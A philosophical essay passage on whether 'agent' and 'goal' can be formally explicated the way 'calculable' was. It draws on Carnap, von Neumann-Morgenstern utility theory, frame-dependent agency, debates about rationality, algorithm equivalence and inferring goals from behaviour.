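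In Shapiro's view, the usage of the 1930s did not settle this question. Logicians kept the usual definition because it was fruitful. It lets them list all the computable partial functions mechanically, and the diagonal argument, which produces a computable function that is not primitive recursive, does not produce a computable function outside this list. The two definitions agree on every function that has a value for every input, such as addition.

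Neither concept had settled borders, but both had a large and varied core of examples that stayed the same however people decided the borderline cases. People also agreed on how to describe the new cases. Everyone could count the edges of the frame, and everyone knew what the method for h does with each input. The disputes were therefore about which concept to adopt, and mathematicians could see which choice led to better theorems. An explication could succeed even if it dropped some core examples, as long as it kept most of them, as when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish.

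### Eight test cases for "agent"

People can easily pick examples that suit their favourite definition of "agent", so it helps to use a fixed list: an adult human, a bacterium, a thermostat, a chess program, a company, a language model with tools, a river and a black hole.

Hardly anyone disputes that an adult human is an agent. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) calls the adult human, considered as a moral agent, the paradigm for agency. It is about as clear that the river and the black hole are not agents. A river acts on its valley in the very broad sense that anything that causes a change acts on something, but people who ask whether a system is an agent rarely mean this. The black hole is the harder test of the two. It keeps its boundary for a very long time, and matter that comes too close ends up inside it wherever the matter started, so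 a definition that requires only persistence or reliable results may count it as an agent.

The published definitions disagree about the other five cases. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's well-known definition, from their 1995 AI textbook, counts anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it as an agent. The standard conception in philosophy requires a capacity for intentional action, which usually means acting for reasons. Barandiaran and colleagues set three conditions. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings, rather than rely on an observer to do so. It must actively modulate its interaction with those surroundings, and it must do this according to its own norms, by which it can succeed or fail. The third condition excludes planets, which cannot fail to obey the law of gravity, but not bacteria, which can fail to find food.

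The table shows what these three definitions seem to imply. "Disputed" means that people who accept the definition disagree about the case.

| Case | Senses and acts | Acts intentionally | Sets itself apart and follows its own norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bacterium | Yes | Usually no | Yes |
| Thermostat | Yes | Usually no | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Disputed | No |
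| Company | Yes | Disputed | Unclear |
| Language model with tools | Yes | Disputed | No |
| River | No | No | No |
| Black hole | No | No | No |

The definitions agree on the first row and the last two. An adult human has a body, a language, plans, a metabolism and a conscious mind, so a human will satisfy a definition based on almost any of these. A river has none of them. So, unlike Ackermann's function, the agreed cases of agents and non-agents seldom help distinguish between serious definitions.

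### Where the informal definitions part

People use the thermostat to reject definitions, but not always as the same kind of evidence. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, note that some accounts would count a sufficiently complex thermostat as an agent, and object, from intuition rather than survey data, that most people would not want to. They propose that a system is an agent only if its past activity changes how it processes information, which excludes thermostats. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also excludes them, because a thermostat compares the temperature with a set point but does not assess what is significant. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) says that calling a thermostat "agent-like" uses the word broadly and metaphorically.

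Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether companies are agents, though they could agree about how companies work. Peter French argued that a company is an agent because its organization chart and rules for making decisions turn the intentions of individuals into a corporate decision. Christian List holds that firms, courts and states can have representations of the world and motivations to act, and that social science could not make sense of their behaviour without assuming this. Manuel Velasquez argued instead that a company's actions always originate in its members, and that the company has intentions only in an "as-if" sense.

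The verdicts on language models are further apart. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, write that systems built on large models arguably show the highest level of agency observed so far in AI. Fourie reports that Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros concluded that current language models are not agents at all. They differ partly because Wissuchek and Zschech look at what a system does and do not require its goals to originate in the system, while Barandiaran and Almendros require norms that come from the system's own conditions of existence.

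Some of the variety is mere ambiguity. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that in law an agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. But in a 1996 definition that Barandiaran and colleagues quote, an autonomous agent pursues "its own agenda". A lawyer and a computer scientist who use the word in these two ways have different explicanda, which clarification is enough to separate. Other differences would remain after clarification. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders require interactivity, autonomy and adaptability but not goals, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues make goals or norms essential.

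Bent (2025) argues in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* that this has become a practical problem. Two papers at the same AI conference centred on "agents", but in one these were language models linked together to make medical decisions, and in the other they were programs trained by trial and error to play games such as hide and seek. Tests for AI agents also rest on different assumptions about what an agent is, so their results are hard to compare. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings had already warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term".

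Bent proposes three minimum requirements for an agent. It must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment. It must pursue goals through several planned steps and adapt those goals to circumstances. It must also keep track of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next. Simple chatbots and old-fashioned expert systems don't meet these requirements. A robot vacuum cleaner does, and a language model with tools may, depending on how its developers built it. A chess program seems to fail because its goal never changes, even though it plans ahead.

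This is a reasonable way to make the word more useful to engineers, but the requirements draw on recurring themes in earlier definitions, not on a list of cases that a definition must get right. Someone who thinks a chess program is obviously an agent and a vacuum cleaner obviously isn't could not point to an agreed example to support that view.

### Agreement about moving triangles

People often agree about goals, sometimes very closely. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944), undergraduate women watched a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. Heider and Simmel made the film by moving cardboard cutouts a little between exposures.

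They asked the first group, of 34, to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people and in two cases birds. The exception wrote of triangles and rectangles, but even she called the large triangle "he" at one point. They told the second group, of 36, to treat the movements as human actions. The group did so, as expected, but also agreed on the details. Thirty-five of them used words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully" for the large triangle, and 33 said that the disc went into the "house" for protection or to get away from the fight.

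A third group, of 44, watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied far more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner about to be executed, and in another, a husband and wife were quarrelling over a child. When the three shapes circled the house with the large triangle in front, four viewers thought the others were chasing it, and five thought it was leading them. They all saw the same movement, but the goals they saw in it depended on the rest of the story.

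The cardboard shapes had no goals. Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of the film led people to see actions, and were not testing whether the viewers were correct. The viewers may not have been entirely wrong, though, because Heider and Simmel themselves wrote in their plot summary that the triangles "fight" and that one "chases" the other two shapes. Perhaps the viewers were partly recovering a story that the film-makers had in mind, but in that case the goals belonged to the film-makers and not to the triangles.

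So observers may agree that a system has goals because they share habits of perception. The John Templeton Foundation's *Biological Agency* (2023) describes a film from the late 1950s that shows a human immune cell crawling among red blood cells in pursuit of a bacterium. This also looks like a chase. One could move the bacterium and see whether the cell changes course, whereas the cardboard triangle would have stayed where it was if someone had moved the disc. A calculation is easier to check than either, since anyone who doubts that a method works by rote can try following it.

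Agreement about which things are agents would also be evidence of what the word refers to if a proposal by Andrew Sims is right. The proposal, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, is that the concept of an agent gets its referent from a simple mental mechanism, which disposes people to treat agents as a distinct kind of thing. Even then, people's shared reactions could not all be correct, because the mechanism evidently also responds to cardboard, which is not an agent.

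### Whether the disagreement reaches the core

Pairs of events such as the dive and the fall are the best evidence that people disagree only about the borders. Barandiaran and colleagues, who want to count bacteria as agents, say that the tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease are not actions, and philosophers who restrict agency to intentional action would agree. Defenders of the standard theory also accept that the climber did not act, although this is awkward for them, which is a good sign that the verdict does not simply follow from a theory. Many disputes about human agency are not about such verdicts. For example, Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents because they care about which of their desires move them, and J. David Velleman later objected that the standard theory leaves out the agent's own part in an action. Both were asking what human agency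 consists in and did not doubt that humans act, so their disagreement looks more like one about intension than about extension.

The two main camps, however, do not start from the same paradigm. Fourie takes it to be the adult human. Barandiaran and colleagues say that even very simple cell-like systems are a paradigmatic example of genuine agency. Davidson held that only humans have the mental attitudes that intentional action requires, because those attitudes require language. So one camp's model example does not count as an agent in the relevant sense for the other camp. People did not disagree about polyhedra in this way. Some called the picture frame a monster, but nobody considered it a typical polyhedron.

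Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that a system is an agent only relative to a "reference frame", a set of choices about where the system ends, what causes its actions, which goals are meaningful and what counts as adapting. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. Both descriptions fit the behaviour perfectly. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends on a further choice, which they call arbitrary, in clear cases as much as in doubtful ones.

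Kagan and colleagues object that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. That objection may be hasty, since speed also depends on a frame of reference and physicists measure it exactly. But physicists know how to convert a speed between frames, while Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame for agency. Their argument also relies on the core of accepted examples that it seems to threaten. They need some way to tell meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and the rock is a good illustration because readers already agree that it is not trying to get down the hill.

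Disagreement about which systems are agents does seem to reach the core, because people agree firmly about humans and rivers but not about what either is an example of. They agree more about which events are actions, so someone who wants to define "agent" might do well to start with pairs such as a dive and a fall, or a wave of the hand and a tremor. But these pairs all come from humans, and a pair that everyone would accept is much harder to think of for a company or a language model.

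## Structure a concept has before it is formalized

Pairs of examples such as a dive and a fall can show that a definition of "agent" is wrong, but they don't help much with writing a better one. The logicians who defined calculability had more than examples to work with, because their concept already had a good deal of mathematical structure.

### Two ways of being close to mathematics

Some concepts apply to things that are already mathematical. "Effectively calculable" applies to functions on the natural numbers, and "valid", in Kreisel's version, applies to arguments in a formal language. Because these objects were exact, a definition only had to pick out the ones that fell under the concept. That made proofs possible very early. For example, the function d, which differs from every primitive recursive function, was well defined before anyone had an exact definition of "calculable".

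Turing had to describe a person doing a calculation in mathematical terms. This was easier because calculating by rote already consists of separate steps performed on written symbols, so an ordinary description of it is nearly mathematical. The behavior of an agent pursuing a goal, such as a woman hurrying to catch a train, is harder to divide into such steps and symbols.

Other concepts apply to physical things that people can order or combine in ways that numbers can represent. Anyone can hold two rods side by side to see which is longer, or lay them end to end to make a longer one. Neither operation needs a ruler, but together they almost determine how to assign numbers to lengths. If the number for the combined rod must be the sum of the other two, only the unit is left to choose.

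Temperatures don't add up like this, since combining two bowls of water at 30 degrees doesn't make water at 60. A mixture has roughly the average temperature of its parts. For example, equal amounts of water at 20 and 60 degrees mix to give water at about 40. Preferences can be combined in a similar way.

### From warm to warmer to 25 degrees

Carnap distinguished three kinds of concept. Classificatory concepts only sort things into groups, comparative concepts rank them by more and less, and quantitative concepts assign them numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his method, in many important cases a science seems to have moved through these in order, from "warm" to "warmer than" to "25 degrees centigrade".

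A comparative concept can take the form "warmer than" or the less familiar form "at least as warm as", which Carnap preferred. One can use "at least as warm as" to define both "equally warm" and "warmer than". Two things are equally warm if each is at least as warm as the other, and x is warmer than y if x is at least as warm as y but y is not at least as warm as x. "Warmer than" is not enough to define "equally warm", because if neither of two things is warmer, they may be equal or there may be no way to compare them.

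Carnap allowed that a concept may let us compare some cases but not others. We may be able to say which of two physicists has achieved more, but not know how to compare a physicist with a historian. "More of an agent than" seems to have the same difficulty. Most people would probably put a dog above a thermostat and a thermostat above a rock. But a chess program plans many moves ahead and can only play chess, while a bacterium copes with a changing world without planning at all. To put both on one scale, someone would have to decide how much foresight is worth how much flexibility, and ordinary use of the word "agent" doesn't settle that.

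Carnap also warned that the last step is common but not inevitable. Some psychological concepts may have no good quantitative explicatum, and a comparative or classificatory one may be more fruitful. His warning applies to the several numerical measures of goal-directedness that researchers have proposed, since a measure can be exact without matching any order that people already recognized.

### What preference supplies

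People can say they prefer a concert to a film without putting a number on either. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when such comparisons are enough to determine numbers. They stated the conditions as axioms in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), added a proof in the second edition, and compared their problem with the early history of measuring heat.

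Their method uses lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, adding up to 1. If L and M are lotteries, pL + (1 − p)M is the lottery that gives L with probability p and M otherwise. L ≽ M means that the person choosing finds L at least as good as M, L ≻ M that she prefers L, and L ∼ M that she is indifferent between them. In a common modern version, there are four axioms, for any lotteries L, M and N:

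1. **Completeness.** L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
2. **Transitivity.** If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
3. **Continuity.** If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then for some probability p, M ∼ pL + (1 − p)N.
4. **Independence.** For any p greater than 0 and at most 1, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

Suppose that there are finitely many outcomes, and let L(x) be the probability that L gives outcome x. The theorem is that someone's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that

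L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(x)u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)u(x).

The sums are expected utilities, averages of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. Another function u' represents the same preferences in this way if and only if u' = a·u + b for some numbers a > 0 and b.

For example, a woman likes a concert best, then a film, then an evening at home. Let u(concert) = 1 and u(home) = 0. To find the utility of the film, we ask what chance of a concert, with home as the alternative, she would find exactly as good as a certain film. If she answers 0.6, then u(film) = 0.6. Now she has to choose between two lotteries:

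| | Concert | Film | Home | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58 |
| M | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.62 |

She must prefer M, although it gives her only half the chance of a concert. By independence, she can replace the film in each lottery with the gamble she finds equally good. L then gives her a 58% chance of the concert and M a 62% chance, with an evening at home otherwise. Since she prefers the concert to staying at home, the axioms require her to take the larger chance.

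With a = 50 and b = 10, the three utilities become 60, 40 and 10. L now scores 39 and M scores 41, so the order is the same. Temperature scales differ in the same way, since a Fahrenheit temperature is 1.8 times the Celsius one plus 32. So it makes no sense to say the concert is twice as good as something else, just as 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. But ratios of differences are meaningful because they don't change with the scale. The step from home to film is 0.6 of the step from home to concert on both utility scales.

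The order of the three outcomes would not have determined this. If we square the original utilities, we get 1, 0.36 and 0, which keep the outcomes in the same order, but L now scores 0.508 and M 0.452, even though she chooses M. Her choices between lotteries make the scale nearly unique, as mixing water does for temperature.

People's preferences did not have all of this structure before they were formalized. Completeness rules out people who cannot compare a life as a physicist with a life as a historian. Independence conflicts with how many people choose, as the economist Maurice Allais pointed out in 1953. In a version of his example with round numbers, most people would rather have one million for certain than a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them would also rather have a 10% chance of five million than an 11% chance of one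 million.

No utility function fits both choices. Let the utility of nothing be 0, that of one million be s, and that of five million be t. The first choice requires s > 0.1t + 0.89s, so 0.11s > 0.1t. The second requires 0.1t > 0.11s. The statistician Leonard Savage, who defended similar axioms, made both choices when Allais asked him and later decided that he had made a mistake. People correct themselves in much the same way when a thermometer reading doesn't match their sense of warmth. But some people stand by both choices, and they have no instrument like a thermometer to check their judgment against.

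Von Neumann and Morgenstern were able to make an ideal of consistent choice exact because people already compared outcomes and gambles in a mostly orderly way, though with exceptions that the axioms don't allow.

### What the theorem leaves out

We can apply the theorem only after specifying whose preferences are in question. For example, we could print a table that ranks every lottery by its expected utility for the woman in the example. The ranking would satisfy all four axioms, even though the table can't choose anything. We can therefore use the axioms to check whether a thing's choices are consistent, but not to explain what makes it capable of choosing.

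To apply "agent" and "goal" to a physical system, we first have to specify the system's boundary, the actions it can take, the observations it receives and the outcomes it can bring about. We do this so easily with people that we hardly notice, but it is harder with a thermostat. If an engineer draws the boundary around the sensor and the switch, the actions are turning the heating on and off, and the position of the dial is an observation. If she includes the boiler, a broken boiler is part of the agent's own failure rather than bad luck. If she also includes the householder who turns the dial, the system sets the desired temperature itself instead of receiving it from outside.

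How we evaluate a choice also depends on how we describe its outcomes. Heating a room wastefully is a worse choice for a thermostat than heating it cheaply only if the gas bill counts as well as the temperature. Even consistency can depend on the description. Someone who takes an apple over an orange, an orange over a pear and a pear over an apple seems to violate transitivity. But there is no violation if "an apple when I could have had an orange" and "an apple when I could have had a pear" are different outcomes. A definition of consistent choice is therefore of little use without a limit on how finely one may divide outcomes.

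Logicians also had to settle what their subject was, but they had an easier time. They agreed that they were studying functions on the natural numbers, and people's views about the person calculating a function did not change which function it was.

### Whether agency depends on a frame

Abel and colleagues think these choices are unavoidable. Their argument that agency depends on a reference frame has four parts, one for each property they think an agent must have: it has a boundary, it is the source of its own actions, it has goals, and it adapts.

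We can draw the boundary between an agent and its environment in different places. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of someone using a stick to feel the way. We can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, when a learning program is built on a neural network, we could treat the whole network as the agent, or only its last few layers, with the rest as part of the environment. The computer scientist Nan Jiang showed that moving the boundary can change important quantities, as well as which policy is best.

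This may only mean that we are now describing a different thing. A person with a stick is longer than the person alone, but that doesn't make length relative to a frame. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their case does not rest on boundaries alone.

Abel and colleagues' second argument comes from work by Zachary Kenton and others on finding agents in a causal model, which is a diagram of variables and their influences on one another. Kenton's group noted that whether the method finds an agent depends on which variables the model includes. But some choices of variables are bad. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, a model that leaves out the ball might make the wall look like the source of its own movement, and adding the ball corrects this. Abel and colleagues need a case in which two good models of the same system give different results about whether it contains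 an agent. They say such cases exist, but they don't work through one.

They argue that any behaviour fits some goal, so we need a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones. One candidate, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system has a goal if describing it as having that goal is useful, for instance for predicting what it will do.

On adaptation, they consider a rule that always gives the same response to the same input. We might call the rule adaptive, because its response changes with the input, or not adaptive, because the rule itself never changes. This looks more like an ambiguity than a dependence on a frame. An ordinary thermostat responds to the temperature but doesn't learn from it. "Responds" and "learns" are two explicanda, like the two senses of "confirms", and the disagreement may disappear once we say which we mean.

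The four claims also do not establish the conclusion, because two properties can each depend on a frame while their combination does not. Whether a train is moving east depends on the frame, and so does whether it is moving west, but it is not moving both east and west in any frame. Showing that agency itself depends on the frame would require a system that has all four properties in one acceptable frame and lacks at least one in another. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical and that they give neither an exact definition of a frame nor a formal proof.

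It seems right that we must make several commitments before we can say whether something is an agent, but it doesn't follow that these commitments are arbitrary. Zoologists also had to decide what to count as a fish, and they had good reasons for their choice. Abel and colleagues evidently think some choices are better than others, since two of their four claims are about "plausible" boundaries and "plausible" variables.

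### Frames in physics and in arithmetic

In physics, dependence on a frame is not a problem, because physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, her speed is 1 in the train's frame and 1 + 30 = 31 in the platform's. For speeds u and v near the speed of light, c, the conversion is (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²) instead of u + v, but it is just as definite. Some facts are the same in every frame, such as whether two trains collide. The basic laws of physics take their simplest form in inertial frames, which physicists can identify by testing whether a body with no forces acting on it keeps moving at the same speed in a straight line.

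Calculability also depends on something like a frame, because people calculate with numerals, not numbers. For example, no Turing machine can work out, for every n, whether the nth Turing machine stops when started on a blank tape. But suppose we wrote every number as its usual numeral followed by a letter, "a" if the machine with that number stops and "b" if it doesn't. Anyone could find the answer by looking at the letter.

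This notation does not undermine the definition of calculability, because nobody could count in it by rote. To write down the next number, one would need to know whether the next machine stops. It is reasonable to require that people can count in a notation by rote, and all notations that meet this requirement provably give the same calculable functions. One can translate between any two of them by counting in both at once until one reaches the numeral to be translated.

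"Agent" has no such test yet. If every frame is allowed, hardly anything is an agent in all of them. For example, we can treat everything that has happened to a person so far as her input, and describe her as following one fixed rule from histories to actions. In that frame, she never adapts. But a rock has a goal in a frame that allows "rolling downhill" as one. To rule out both frames, we need a reason that doesn't assume that people are agents and rocks are not.

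Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might provide one, but leave this for future work. The suggestion is sensible, since it is hard to predict what a person will do next from a rule that covers her whole history, and easy to predict a rock without mentioning goals. But someone would still have to show that the frames that predict well classify the same systems as agents, or at least show how to convert between their classifications. The examples from physics and arithmetic give some hope that this is possible but don't show that it is, because in both cases people had to find the conversions.

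### Momentum or fitness

In the 2018 essay "Realism about rationality", the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo asked whether rationality has the kind of structure that mathematics could capture. He compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum has a precise equation, mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is indispensable in biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because fitness depends on the whole organism and its environment.

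Ngo used "realism about rationality" for the view that reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum. People who hold this view find it natural to suppose there is an ideal decision theory, or a simple and powerful theory of intelligence in general. Ngo was sceptical, mainly because intelligence in humans, animals and neural networks is so messy. He also doubted that we can learn much by imagining people as perfectly consistent agents and then making them much more intelligent.

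Several people replied that fitness is a poor example of a concept that resists mathematics. If fitness is the expected number of descendants, biologists can prove things about it too. Suppose half of a population carries a gene, and carriers leave 1.1 descendants on average while the others leave 1. In the next generation, the share of carriers will be (0.5 × 1.1)/(0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 1), or about 52.4%. The equation is exact, but biologists have no formula for deriving the 1.1 from the organism's teeth, legs and digestion, so they have to estimate it by counting descendants.

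This reply seems correct, and it also weakens the contrast that Ngo drew. Utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is like fitness, because we know exactly how utilities combine with probabilities but not how to work out someone's utilities from her brain. A concept can therefore have enough structure for a good theory even if nobody can reduce it to simpler parts. But biologists can count an organism's descendants only because they agree fairly well on what organisms and descendants are, and there is no similar agreement on what an agent is.

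Another reply was that Ngo had confused a general theory with a description of particular cases. Nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, but there may be a fairly simple theory of what coastlines are possible on a planet. In the same way, brains could be messy even if there were a simple theory of intelligence in general. On this view we should expect such a theory, because we use rationality to find simple theories of everything else. Ngo answered that mathematics lets us analyse noughts and crosses but is much more complicated than the game. That seems fair, because we can use intelligence to find simple laws even if intelligence itself isn't simple.

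Ngo later reframed the worry, suggesting that "more intelligent" may make sense even if "perfectly rational" does not, just as one animal can be fitter than another although "perfect fitness" means nothing. In Carnap's terms, the comparative concept might be sound even if the ideal at the end of the scale does not exist. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives some support to the other side, since it exactly describes at least one part of perfect rationality, consistency between preferences. But a perfectly consistent agent could still be very stupid about how to get what it wants.

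The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, looked for mathematical foundations for reliable AI agents. Part of the debate over the value of this work was about how exact a theory has to be. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's case against relying on such work has three premises: that it is very hard to use an imprecise theory to build things two or more levels of abstraction above it, that real AI systems with general intelligence would be at least that far above a mathematical theory of rationality, and that such theories will always be imprecise. Shah compared this with engineering, where people can build a search engine on top of logic gates because logic gates are so predictable.

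Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, thought that rationality was probably closer to fitness than to momentum, but that people should study it anyway. He pointed out that "modelling agency exactly" could mean either knowing how to build an agent from the ground up or being able to predict what any AI system will do. *Something like realism about rationality* records that he expected knowing how to build an agent to help with predicting AI systems, even if the predictions were only rough.

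The difference matters for systems that nobody designed as agents. An engineer who builds an agent from a theory decides in advance where its boundary is and what its actions, observations and outcomes are. Someone who studies a trained neural network has to identify these, and several choices may fit about equally well. So an exact theory of agents could be correct and still be hard to apply to a network trained without it. Ngo has since changed his mind and now holds a view very close to the realism he criticized.

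## Targets fixed by what falls under them

Someone who has settled where a trained network's boundary lies, and what the network can observe and do, still has to work out its goal. That requires some idea of what would make an answer correct. For calculability this was fairly simple, because a definition only had to pick out the right functions.

### Why an extension is easier to match

Even without agreeing on what an informal concept means, people can often check whether it has the same extension as a formal one. One counterexample shows that the extensions differ, and sometimes a proof can show that they match, as the squeezing argument does for validity. There is no agreed test for whether two concepts have the same intension.

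In *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, the philosopher Michael Rescorla accepts that the calculable functions are the recursive ones but denies that Turing analysed what it means to calculate one. If the definition of calculating names one notation for numbers, such as rows of strokes, it doesn't describe what someone does when calculating in Roman numerals. If it allows every notation that people can translate into numbers by rote, it relies on the idea it was supposed to define. Logicians never had to settle this, because it makes no difference to which functions are calculable.

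### Computable functions and algorithms

Experts still disagree about how to define "algorithm", a term from the same field as "computable function". Gurevich (2025) writes in *Basic interactive algorithms* that logicians did not dispute the meaning of "effectively calculable" from the 1930s to the 1950s. This slightly overstates their agreement, since some of them thought a computable function should be feasible to compute. The meaning of "algorithm" has certainly been less stable. Since the 1960s, computer scientists have widened it to cover methods that use random choices or quantum measurements.

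The word "algorithm" was hard to define even before that. Two methods compute the same function if they always give the same outputs for the same inputs, but they may still be different algorithms. Two programs in different languages may also express the same algorithm. In 2001 the logician Richard Shore asked for a definition that would let us tell when two programs do this, and he listed the task among problems that were "probably pie-in-the-sky".

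*When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no equivalence relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". An equivalence relation holds between everything and itself, holds in both directions if it holds in one, and is transitive. The natural approach to defining an algorithm needs such a relation, because it treats an algorithm as a class of equivalent programs.

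One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The modern version uses remainders. Starting from 44 and 12, it divides 44 by 12 to get remainder 8, divides 12 by 8 to get remainder 4, and divides 8 by 4 to get remainder 0, so the answer is 4. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, and takes five subtractions to get from 44 and 12 to 4 and 4. Most mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm, but a child who has not learned to divide can follow only Euclid's version.

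Another example comes from how Andreas Blass puts exam papers in alphabetical order. With 64 papers, he makes 16 stacks of four, sorts each stack by inserting the papers one at a time where they belong, and then merges the stacks in pairs until only one is left. This would be the standard algorithm mergesort if he started with 64 stacks of one paper, and insertion sort, also standard, if he started with a single stack of 64. He could also start with stacks of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, and doubling the size of the stacks hardly seems to make a new algorithm. But if none of the six doublings from 1 to 64 makes a new algorithm, transitivity implies that mergesort and insertion sort are the same algorithm. Computer scientists would not accept that, since in the worst case mergesort needs 321 comparisons for 64 papers and insertion sort needs 2,016.

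Blass and colleagues also think that whether two algorithms are the same depends on people's purposes. Suppose that one program computes g, another computes f, and we want f(g(x)). We can store all of g(x) and then run the program for f on it, or we can recompute each character of g(x) whenever the program for f needs it. The second way saves memory but takes longer. Someone with plenty of memory and time may see this difference as a detail, while someone who studies the limits of computation may see two algorithms.

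The exam papers show that "same algorithm" is vague, but vagueness alone doesn't prevent explication. People could agree that mergesort ends at stacks of eight, but nothing in existing usage favours eight over four, so this would be a decision rather than a discovery. Logicians also made some decisions about "calculable", such as ignoring limits of time and paper, but after that they did not have to choose which functions to include.

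Middelburg (2024), in *On the Formalization of the Notion of an Algorithm*, nevertheless tries to construct a definition. He begins with what he calls a proto-algorithm, which is roughly a flow chart of operations and yes-or-no tests, together with an account of what each operation and test does. He then defines three equivalence relations:

- Two proto-algorithms are isomorphic if their charts match box for box and the corresponding boxes do corresponding things.
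- They are algorithmically equivalent if each can imitate the other step by step. A chart that draws one box twice can be equivalent in this way to a chart that draws it once.
- They are computationally equivalent if each can imitate the other's operations in order, ignoring the tests. Adding a redundant test makes no difference here.

Middelburg argues that the right relation must lie between isomorphism and computational equivalence, and that algorithmic equivalence is "likely" appropriate. This resembles a squeezing argument, but the bounds don't meet, since he gives examples that separate all three relations, so someone has to choose which relation to use. If we match each input with itself, algorithmic equivalence makes the two versions of Euclid's algorithm different algorithms, because they take different numbers of steps. Mathematicians who think of them as one algorithm have been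 given no reason to change their minds.

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, orders algorithms by which programs implement them instead of using equivalence classes, so one algorithm can include another. For example, any program that carries out the subtraction version of Euclid's method also carries out the division version, because repeated subtraction is one way of finding a remainder. But a program that carries out the division version could use long division instead. This ordering seems to fit Euclid's method better, but it replaces the question of when two algorithms are the same with a different one.

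### What "has goal G" would apply to

The extension of "calculable" is a set of functions. The extension of "has goal G" would be the set of systems that have that goal, and a complete account would list every pair of a system and a goal it has. To write the list, we would need to know when two descriptions refer to the same goal.

Functions cause no difficulty of this kind, because whether a function is calculable doesn't depend on how we describe it. Let f(n) be 1 for every n if it rained in Athens on the day Socrates was born, and 0 for every n if it didn't. Nobody will ever know which function this is, but it is calculable either way, because a method that always writes 1 is effective and so is one that always writes 0.

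Goals are different, as the story of Oedipus shows. He wants to marry Jocasta, the queen of Thebes, who is his mother, although neither of them knows it. When he marries Jocasta, he marries his mother, because a wedding involves the same two people however we describe them. But marrying his mother is not his goal. If someone told him who she was, he would call off the wedding.

We could ignore this and define a goal by the outcome itself, in which case Oedipus did have the goal of marrying his mother. This makes the extension tidier, but it does not help us predict what he would do if he learned the truth, or explain his horror when he does. If we instead make the description part of the goal, we have to decide how finely to distinguish descriptions. "Marry Jocasta" and "marry the queen" may be one goal or two, depending on what Oedipus would do if she lost her throne, and he may never have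 thought about that.

Beliefs raise the same problem. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes someone who says she left her keycard at home, and suggests that there may be no fact about whether she believes it is on the bed, in the cupboard or in a coat pocket. If so, even the best possible definition of "goal" could leave some pairs undecided.

### One policy and three accounts of it

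We could try to infer goals from behaviour instead of asking people for descriptions. A policy gives the action a system takes in each situation, and a reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add a planner, which is whatever turns a reward function into a policy. A person's planner includes all her good sense and all her biases. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, then p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R.

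For example, a woman takes her umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it is dry. Let R be 1 for what she does and 0 for what she doesn't do:

| Weather | Action | R | −R | Zero reward | Does she do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Take umbrella | 1 | −1 | 0 | Yes |
| Rain | Leave it | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Dry | Take umbrella | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Dry | Leave it | 1 | −1 | 0 | Yes |

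She may be a perfect maximizer of R. She may be a perfect minimizer of −R, who wants to get wet but always chooses the action that serves that desire worst. Or she may have no preferences and follow a fixed rule. All three accounts predict the same action in all weathers, so watching her for longer won't show which is right. The maximizer in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof considers only the next reward, but the point also holds for one that plans ahead, because the policy with the highest total R also has the lowest total −R.

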